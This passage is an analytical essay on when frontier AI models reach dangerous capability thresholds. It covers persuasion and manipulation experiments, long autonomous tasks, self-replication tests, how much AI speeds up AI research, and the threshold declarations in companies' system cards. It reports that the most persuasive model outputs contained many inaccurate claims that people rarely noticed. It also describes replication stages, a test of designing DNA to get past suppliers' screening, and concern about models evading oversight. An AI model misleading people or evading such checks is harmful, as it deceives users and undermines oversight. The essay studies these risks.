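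The largest gain, 3.50 points, came from OpenAI's own updates to GPT-4o, and outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed or whether it was trying to make the model more persuasive. Post-training can also raise general capability, as it did for o3, so a gain from post-training may not be independent of the general factor.

Some evidence suggests that persuasiveness was partly independent of general capability. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, yet the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive, at 11.8 points compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4o's index score may be for an earlier version, so the comparison is only suggestive.

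If scale adds 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 3.50 points equals the gain expected from about 160 times as much compute. Persuasion therefore has a shallow slope and potentially large residuals in the crossing-date model, the combination that makes dates hardest to predict. A developer that chose to train for persuasion could reach a threshold years earlier than it would through general progress. The developer need not be a leading company, since a small open model gained about 3 points from a method that other groups could copy.

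### Newer models without persuasion training

Two studies from 2026 suggest a larger role for general capability. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 Americans and added no persuasion training. They measured the share of people who supported the model's side, so their percentage points aren't comparable with the points above. On a question about college fees for illegal immigrants, four models available in August 2025 raised support by 20 points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. An earlier study by a team that included all three researchers had found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and human campaign material.

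Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability made models substantially more persuasive. Their ranking of the newer models doesn't fit this neatly, because Gemini 3, the most recently released of the four, came third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 18.7 points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. The order also changed with the instructions. With a plain request to persuade, GPT-5 had an effect of 20.4 points and Claude 17.4. With an instruction to use information, GPT-5's effect fell to 11.0 and Claude's rose to 20.3. GPT-5's drop is larger than the 6.9-point gap between Claude and Grok 4.

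The August and November experiments are hard to compare because the models argued only one side of each issue in August and both sides in November. But Grok 4 took part in both, so it can serve as a rough baseline. On the minimum wage, Anthropic's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 points to 6.0 with its newer model, and Google's grew from 1.4 to 2.9. OpenAI went from 1.0 points behind Grok 4 to 3.8 ahead. The changes on immigration were in the same direction. Each change is within the margin of error or close to it, but together they are weak evidence of modest progress in a few months.

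The other study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared skilled people with released models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, who had weeks to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some of the debaters later spent about eight hours practising with the AI that had beaten them.

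| Persuader | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament for the public | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The unlimited models' effect was not far below the 15.9 points that the *Science* study had estimated for all factors combined. However, the debaters had picked the 10 issues they thought easiest to argue, which probably raised all the measured effects. Even without special training, newer models are probably more persuasive than older ones, but these experiments can't show by how much.

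Much of the models' advantage over people came from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Slowing the models and shortening their messages cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and removed their lead over the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

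If models persuade people through the number of claims they make, general capability helps them find more to say, but even a mediocre model writes faster than any debater. Chen and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. In the conversations they studied, citing sources and numbers had almost no association with persuasion, while urging people to take a specific action had a strong one. Neither result establishes causation, since a model may behave differently with someone who is already changing their mind.

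### Persuasion and accuracy

Unlike most benchmark scores, persuasiveness and accuracy don't rise together. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% as accurate, but the share was usually lower where persuasion was higher. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combination of settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

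Better models weren't reliably more accurate. Among open models given the same post-training, larger ones were more accurate. But in one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which came out over two years earlier.

The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and became no more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material. People rarely notice the false claims. In the study with debaters, the share of false claims had only a 0.05 correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

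### Why a persuasion threshold is hard to place

An exploit works or fails and a cell culture grows or dies, but persuasion comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how large an effect is dangerous. Small differences in that threshold greatly change the compute needed to reach it. In the *Science* study, leading models had an effect of about 10.6 points, and each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59. At that rate, a threshold of 12 points would require about 8 times as much compute, and a threshold of 15 points almost 600 times as much. A single update like GPT-4o's would cross the 12-point threshold but not the 15-point one.

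The effects also fade. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the debating study again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A threshold for lasting change would therefore be much harder to reach than one for immediate change. But a short-lived effect might be enough to influence a vote if the conversation takes place the day before an election.

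There may also be a limit to how far anyone can be persuaded. In the July 2025 preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues note that influential theories predict hard psychological limits on persuasion. If such a limit exists, AI would never cross a threshold set above it, and the experiments so far don't show where the limit is.

One alternative is to compare models with people, but the result depends on which people and in what setting. Messages from small open models were already as persuasive as human-written ones in early 2024. Leading models beat elite debaters in experiments that began in October 2025, but tied with them when both wrote at the same speed and length. Those conversations were all in text, and people might do better face to face.

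Changes in opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which models tried to get 14,779 people to sign real petitions. In the second, conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But in the first, across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for a petition was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the effect on signing it. The facts-and-evidence approach was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures.

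One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. So a model could cross a threshold for mobilising supporters without getting any better at converting opponents. But signing a petition takes little effort, and these results may not apply to decisions with higher stakes.

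### Political opinions and manipulation over time

The evidence on political opinions is strong by the standards of AI safety research. These experiments had well over 100,000 participants, and most used random assignment and preregistered analyses. The main doubt is whether chatbots would persuade many people outside the laboratory, since the participants were paid and few people may choose to spend ten minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot.

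Manipulation is a different risk. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define it as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied by topic and country. Using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make it more successful. Because the study tested only one model, it can't show whether generally more capable models are better at manipulation.

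*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* covers 15 models and adapts nine automated persuasion tests, most of which use another language model in place of a human as the target. On the eight tests that gave reliable results, the correlation between models' scores and their general capability ranged from 0.90, for arguing a matter of opinion, to −0.57, for convincing the target of something false.

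The negative correlation mostly reflects models' unwillingness to argue for false claims. Claude Fable 5.1 declined to argue for the false claim, directly or indirectly, in 84% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol often corrected the claim instead of supporting it. When GPT-5.6 Sol did argue for it, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. Skill at misleading may therefore follow general capability much more closely than the raw scores suggest. However, the target was a small language model, and people may not be as easy to mislead.

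All of this evidence comes from brief encounters. No experiment followed one person through weeks of AI conversations meant to change a particular belief. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future work. They also note that their persuaders were strangers, and that messages from someone the reader knows can be unusually effective.

The total effect of repeated conversations is highly uncertain. Suppose that each conversation moves a person by 10 points and that 40% of the effect survives each month. With one conversation a month, the total effect just after a conversation would level off at $10/(1-0.4)$, or about 17 points. With one a week and the same rate of fading, it would level off at about 50. Both figures assume that each conversation works as well as the first. People may grow tired of the arguments, which would make the total much smaller, or come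 to trust the model, which could make it larger.

Direct experiments on this are difficult because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm. A study could still have a model argue for something harmless over several months and measure whether each conversation adds to the effect of the earlier ones.

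## Long autonomous tasks and AI research

Autonomous work can involve any subject, unlike cyberoffense, biology and persuasion. A model could spend three days testing a training method or looking for a flaw in a browser, and both would count as autonomous work. Autonomy might therefore just be general capability applied to longer tasks. If so, general capability scores should predict when models will reach autonomy thresholds. But long tasks might also need skills that short ones don't, such as noticing that a plan has failed, and those skills could improve at a different rate.

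### Do long tasks need a separate skill?

A simple calculation shows how general capability alone could produce long time horizons. Suppose a task is a chain of one-minute steps, and a model gets each step right with probability $p$. It completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$, so its 50% horizon in minutes is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of 69 minutes, and one that gets 99.5% right has a horizon of 138 minutes. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, and the model needs no special skill for long tasks.

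If this were the whole explanation, failures would be accidents that could happen on any task. A model working on tasks about as long as its horizon would succeed on some attempts at each task and fail on others. METR normally gives a model six attempts, and the chance of six successes in a row would be under 2%. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed on every attempt at another third. Most failures therefore seem to come from something about the particular task rather than from slips that accumulate over time.

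Under METR's definition of a long task, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Longer tasks therefore pose a different kind of difficulty, and a model may fail one because it lacks a specific skill.

Ho and colleagues found that general capability, as measured by their benchmark index, still predicts time horizons well. But almost all of METR's tasks at that time involved software and had answers that a computer could check. Performance on other kinds of long task would be better evidence of whether autonomy is a separate skill.

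### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

By May 2026, METR's tests had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

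This doubling time is close to earlier estimates. In January, METR calculated doubling times since 2024 of 109 days (3.6 months) with its original tasks and 89 days (2.9 months) with a revised set. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size equals about four months of progress at the current rate.

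A task's difficulty for a model also doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes a person. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian studied only software tasks, but if operating a computer follows the same pattern, models could make up much of their two-year lag there faster than METR's 2025 comparison implied.

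Models did worse on tasks where nobody can quickly check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

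Even so, judgement seems to be improving. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, though the bar was presumably lower than being useful to METR's own staff. Judgement looks like a skill that rises with general capability but started further behind. Nobody can say how many months behind it is, because time horizons can only be measured on tasks with a clear definition of success. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

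Training is one likely reason for the difference, since reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result. Feedback during the task probably matters too. A model designing an evaluation gets no error messages showing what to fix, so 20 more hours of work may make a bad design longer without improving it. Models might therefore cross an autonomy threshold for tasks with a clear goal at about the same time as a hacking threshold, but cross an autonomy threshold for choosing research directions much later.

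### Uneven success within one occupation

OpenAI has measured how autonomously AI agents work on real tasks its researchers give them. The table shows how often the agents finished without anyone stepping in, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
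|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's success curve to these figures, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The length of task the agents could finish half the time therefore doubled about every five months. The length they could finish 80% of the time barely changed, rising from about 13 minutes to 16.

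This is a rough calculation from two data points per month, and the 80% figures extrapolate far below the shortest tasks in the table. The mix of tasks also changed. Researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, which would exaggerate the agents' progress. They may also have begun delegating harder tasks, which would hide some of that progress.

Agents did much worse on this work than on METR's tests. At 50% success, METR's time horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's figures, which is a lag of about 13 months at METR's doubling time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is wider at 80% success, where horizons predicted from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. At the same doubling time, a ratio of 33 is a lag of about 18 months.

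Naam's projections probably overstate the gap. Naam projects an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for leading models on 1 September. METR's longest measured horizon in November was about the same, but at 50% success, which corresponds to about five hours at 80% on METR's usual curve. METR also times people who are new to a task, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code and work faster. If a newcomer takes three times as long, that difference alone accounts for 1.6 doublings, or almost six months of the apparent lag.

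Some of the gap is probably real. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when scoring covers the whole result rather than only whether it passes an automatic test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee in tests of real work.

Success also varied greatly between parts of the same job. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the code as complex. On METR's usual curve, making a task 16 times longer would lower success from 79% to 25%. The monitoring tasks may have been shorter, but the result is still surprising because writing code is one of the things models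 do best.

A researcher has to do both kinds of work, so "automated AI research" doesn't correspond to one level of skill. A company can delegate monitoring to AI long before it can delegate everything. AI reaches the threshold for replacing a whole research team only when it has acquired the last necessary skill, unless people keep doing that part.

When a company declares a threshold crossed also depends on whether the threshold specifies a success rate. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents failed about two thirds of tasks that take four to eight hours. Both statements can be true, because a system that can do a three-day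 task may not do so often. A company that leaves the success rate out of its threshold could declare it crossed a year earlier than one that requires 80%.

In interviews, OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas OpenAI asked about for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas.

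### Tests of self-replication

Autonomous replication is another possible threshold for autonomy. AISI tests some of the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of simplified tasks in controlled environments. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

Success on AISI's software tasks rose similarly. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of tasks that would take an expert at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. Success at replication and at software tasks should rise together if replication mostly uses general software skills, but two rising curves are weak evidence of a common cause.

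The replication scores were also uneven. Models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to copy themselves onto other machines and keep access to them. An average score can overstate a model's chance of completing every stage. For example, a model that succeeded 80% of the time at each of two early stages and 40% of the time at each of two later ones would average 60%, but would complete all four in sequence only about 10% of the time.

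AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. But these results are more than a year old, and the length of software tasks that models can complete has probably doubled about four times since. Models would very likely score higher on the same tasks now. Progress on the later stages would matter most, because those stages kept models from completing the whole sequence.

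### How much AI speeds up AI research

Progress in autonomous research could also change the speed of progress in every other area. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

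METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.7 times its old level. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

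METR's evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. METR didn't run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The share of work that AI leads doesn't fully explain a speed-up of 1.7 times. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, weighted by working time, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. If Claude had done that 26% instantly and nothing else had changed, the work would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). For METR's attribution to be right, Claude must also have helped a lot with work that people led, made extra experiments possible, or taken on much more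 of the work by October.

Progress may instead have jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi about recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that public models alone fit this explanation. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for public models doesn't clearly show an acceleration either. But Anthropic's unreleased models continued the faster trend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, which is hard to reconcile with a single jump. A jump would bring thresholds closer together only once, whereas a lasting speed-up would keep doing so.

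It is less certain whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages: better models do more research work, more work increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The loop could weaken at the second stage, because testing an idea takes computing power as well as labour. Davidson points out that the growth of computing power hasn't accelerated, so a doubling in speed rules out the view that extra labour is nearly useless without a matching increase in computing power. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

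Davidson also thinks reinforcement learning caused some of the recent acceleration by making progress easier, without any increase in effort. Even if the loop isn't self-reinforcing, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. Lifland and colleagues now think AI will probably be able to replace a leading company's human researchers during 2027.

If advances in AI speed up AI research, the time between later thresholds would shrink more than the time between earlier ones. Suppose four thresholds lie 6 points apart on the general capability scale, and progress starts at 15 points a year. At a constant speed, each gap lasts 4.8 months. If the speed doubles after each gap, the gaps last 4.8, 2.4 and 1.2 months.

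### Which gaps would shrink and which might grow

Faster AI research shortens a gap only to the extent that better models are what a domain is waiting for. Suppose a threshold still requires $A$ months of model progress, measured at the old speed, followed by $B$ months of work in laboratories or with people that AI can't hurry. If progress is now $s$ times as fast, models reach the threshold after

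$$t = \frac{A}{s} + B$$

months. The figures below are invented.

| Domain | Model progress needed ($A$) | Other work ($B$) | Crossing at old speed | At twice the speed | At three times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberoffense | 6 months | 0 | Month 6 | Month 3 | Month 2 |
| Autonomous research | 12 months | 0 | Month 12 | Month 6 | Month 4 |
| Biology | 2 months | 13 months | Month 15 | Month 14 | Month 13.7 |

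Doubling the speed cuts the gap between cyberoffense and autonomous research from six months to three. But the gap between autonomous research and biology grows from three months to eight, because the laboratory work takes as long as before.

The gap doesn't always grow. Between a domain $L$ that also needs laboratory work and a domain $C$ that needs only better models, it is

$$t_L - t_C = B + \frac{A_L - A_C}{s}$$

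The gap grows with $s$ only if the laboratory domain needs less model progress than the other. If biology needed 20 months of model progress, doubling the speed would shrink the gap to autonomous research from 21 months to 17, although the gap could never fall below the 13 months of laboratory work. Models already outscore experts on most written biology tests, so the remaining obstacles are probably more practical, and the gap seems more likely to grow unless robots take over much of the laboratory work.

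Persuasion depends on people in a similar way. Training the method that worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments took tens of thousands of conversations with real participants. A company with a popular chatbot could collect reactions from its users quickly, while a small group would have to recruit participants. If the dangerous kind of influence takes months of repeated contact, a more capable model wouldn't shorten that time.

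Domains that depend on computing have physical limits too. Autonomous AI research needs chips and electricity, and designing experiments twice as fast doesn't make them run any faster. Cyberoffense probably needs less computing power than AI research, so a shortage of it could delay the autonomy threshold but barely affect the cyberoffense threshold.

The speed-up may also be uneven. METR's figure of 1.9 is for clearly defined tasks and may not apply to research with vaguer goals. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If AI researchers mainly improve skills whose results a computer can check, coding and hacking will get further ahead of judgement. If they mainly improve pretraining, as the reports about GPT-6.2 Astra hint,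 the gains should reach more domains.

Faster progress would also make it harder to tell when models crossed biology thresholds, because laboratory results would be further out of date when they appeared. The trial of novices ended in August 2025, and its results came out about six months later, in February 2026. In six months, models gain 7 or 8 points on the general index at the pace of 2024 and 2025, and would gain about 15 at twice that pace.

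## When companies declared each threshold reached

Companies mostly use *system cards*, long documents published alongside new models, to explain whether a model has reached a threshold. The cards are the closest thing to a public record of when models crossed thresholds, although the earliest declarations were all precautions.

Anthropic was the first company to act. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that on 22 May 2025 the company announced stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for Claude Opus 4. All its earlier models had the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but its policy required those safeguards for any model it couldn't yet place "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

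OpenAI followed eight weeks later, on 17 July 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*. ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, was the first OpenAI product rated High in biology and chemistry. According to Fortune (2025), High means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this. A month earlier, it had placed its o3 model below High, BGR reported.

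On 5 February 2026, OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity to a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* again describes the rating as a precaution, made without definitive evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less guarded and called it the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI later applied the same protections to GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first of its general-purpose models to have them. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had met its higher threshold, Critical.

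| Risk domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Lower threshold: 22 May 2025 (Claude Opus 4). Higher threshold: not reached by 9 November 2026 (Claude Mythos 5.2) | High: 17 July 2025 (ChatGPT agent) | Covered |
| Cyberoffense | No threshold, but withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 | High: 5 February 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex). Critical: September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | Covered |
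| AI research | Not reached by 9 November 2026 (Claude Mythos 5.2) | Still below High on 5 February 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex) | Covered |
| Persuasion | No threshold | Removed from the threshold system in April 2025 | Covered since 22 September 2025 |

The Google DeepMind column shows only which risks the company's framework covers. Google DeepMind (2025) applies safeguards before a model reaches its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Unlike at the other two companies, a new safeguard at Google therefore doesn't indicate that a model has reached a threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists four versions of the framework since May 2024. The latest, from April 2026, added a second kind of level, the tracked capability level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns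 whether a model could evade human oversight.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold because it doesn't consider cyberattacks catastrophic enough by themselves. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz understands the argument but finds the omission odd. Anthropic has still acted on the risk by keeping Mythos Preview from general release, which is the closest it has come to declaring a cyber threshold reached.

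OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added a threshold that September for models with powerful manipulative abilities that someone could misuse. Anthropic tests whether its models can run an influence campaign by themselves, but has not set a threshold for this. In July 2026, it found that a version of Claude Opus 5 without refusal training was well below the level needed. The equivalent version of Claude Opus 5.5, released two months later, was more capable than that version of Opus 5 but slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

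### How far apart the dates are

| Company | First date | Second date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High in biology | High in cybersecurity | 6.7 months |
| OpenAI | High in cybersecurity | Critical in cybersecurity | About 7 months |
| OpenAI | High in biology | High in AI self-improvement | More than 6.7 months |
| Anthropic | Lower biology threshold | Withholding Mythos Preview | About 11 months |
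| Anthropic | Lower biology threshold | Higher biology threshold | More than 17 months |
| Anthropic | Lower biology threshold | Automated AI research | More than 17 months |

The 203-day gap between OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity ratings is too long to be an accident of release timing. OpenAI also released GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex in that time, so its releases were at most about seven weeks apart on average. It treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology, but rated none of the three High in cybersecurity.

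If OpenAI's ratings were accurate, a model would need about 6 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index to reach High in cybersecurity than to reach High in biology. This is the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Critical took another seven months, so changing the level within one domain shifted the date about as much as changing the domain.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it said it expected models to cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* placed the next coding model below the threshold. The one after that, GPT-5.3-Codex, crossed it less than three months after the warning.

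Anthropic now releases models even more often. AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* gives 16 April 2026 as the release date of Opus 4.7, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. Over that period, Anthropic released a new Opus or Fable model every five weeks on average. Crossings more than five weeks apart would therefore usually show up in different releases. But a model can reach a threshold inside a company before the public hears of it. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

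Dates for similar thresholds at different companies are closer together. Anthropic's lower biology threshold and OpenAI's High threshold both concern help for people with little training, and the companies declared them reached 56 days apart. One would expect a short gap if leading models have similar general capability and biology skill follows from it. But the companies read each other's announcements, and OpenAI may have found it easier to take a precaution that a competitor had already taken.

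### How precaution can create a gap

A company that acts when it can't rule out a danger will act earliest in the domains that are hardest to test. Suppose that its estimate of how far a model is from a threshold has a normally distributed error, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points of general capability. If it declares the threshold reached once there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed, it does so when its best estimate is still $1.28\sigma$ points short. With progress of $v$ points a year, the declaration comes early by

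$$\frac{1.28\,\sigma}{v} \text{ years}$$

If a company waits until it is 90% sure that a model has crossed a threshold, it declares the crossing late by the same amount. In the invented example below, models actually cross the biology and cyberoffense thresholds on the same day, and they improve by 15 points a year.

| Domain | Uncertainty ($\sigma$) | Declared at a 10% chance | Declared at a 90% chance |
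|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 8 points | 8.2 months early | 8.2 months late |
| Cyberoffense | 2 points | 2.1 months early | 2.1 months late |

The precautionary company declares the biology threshold reached six months before the cyberoffense threshold, while the company that waits for strong evidence declares them six months apart in the opposite order. Neither gap reflects a difference in when the models became dangerous in each area.

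OpenAI's actual gap of 6.7 months is about this long. Biology is also harder to test than hacking, because the decisive tests need people and laboratories. But OpenAI lacked definitive evidence in cybersecurity too, so its uncertainty there can't have been very small. Precaution probably explains only part of the gap.

Once a company has put the safeguards in place, it has little reason to find out when a model actually crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that "precisely determining whether the threshold has been crossed is less consequential" then, and that it may discuss the question in less detail. In July 2026, 14 months after Opus 4, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model had passed the lower biology threshold.

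A declaration also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards work from that date. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second general risk assessment, Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests.

### Tests that no longer settle the question

Anthropic gave Opus 5 three kinds of automated test for its lower biology threshold, CB-1, and set a level of "notable" performance on each. The level was 0.80 on two long virology tasks, where Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. It was the expert average of 0.221 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where Opus 5 scored 0.59. The third test was to design DNA that gets past suppliers' safety checks. Opus 5 succeeded for 7 of 10 pathogens by at least one screening method, but even "low concern" required all 10.

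The virology test can no longer help show when a model crossed a threshold, because o3 had already scored almost twice the expert average in spring 2025. The DNA test could still distinguish between models, but Anthropic isn't confident that a higher score means a better chance of evading checks in practice.

The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of one of the few world-leading specialists the project would otherwise need. Anthropic's automated tests for this threshold have become less useful too. One test asks for RNA sequences that score highly on an unknown measurement. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had already given this test to 57 skilled people. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on most measures and slightly better on some.

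Anthropic nevertheless judged Opus 5 the weaker model in biology, partly because of a small experiment that looked more like real work. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 each had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run the design of 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and nothing on its second. It kept getting stuck checking its own work.

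Three runs are very little evidence, as Anthropic partly concedes. If the result holds up, Opus 5 lacked skill at managing a long project, which matters as much for autonomous work as for biology. When models cross CB-2 may then depend on when they overcome that weakness, even if their knowledge of biology stops improving.

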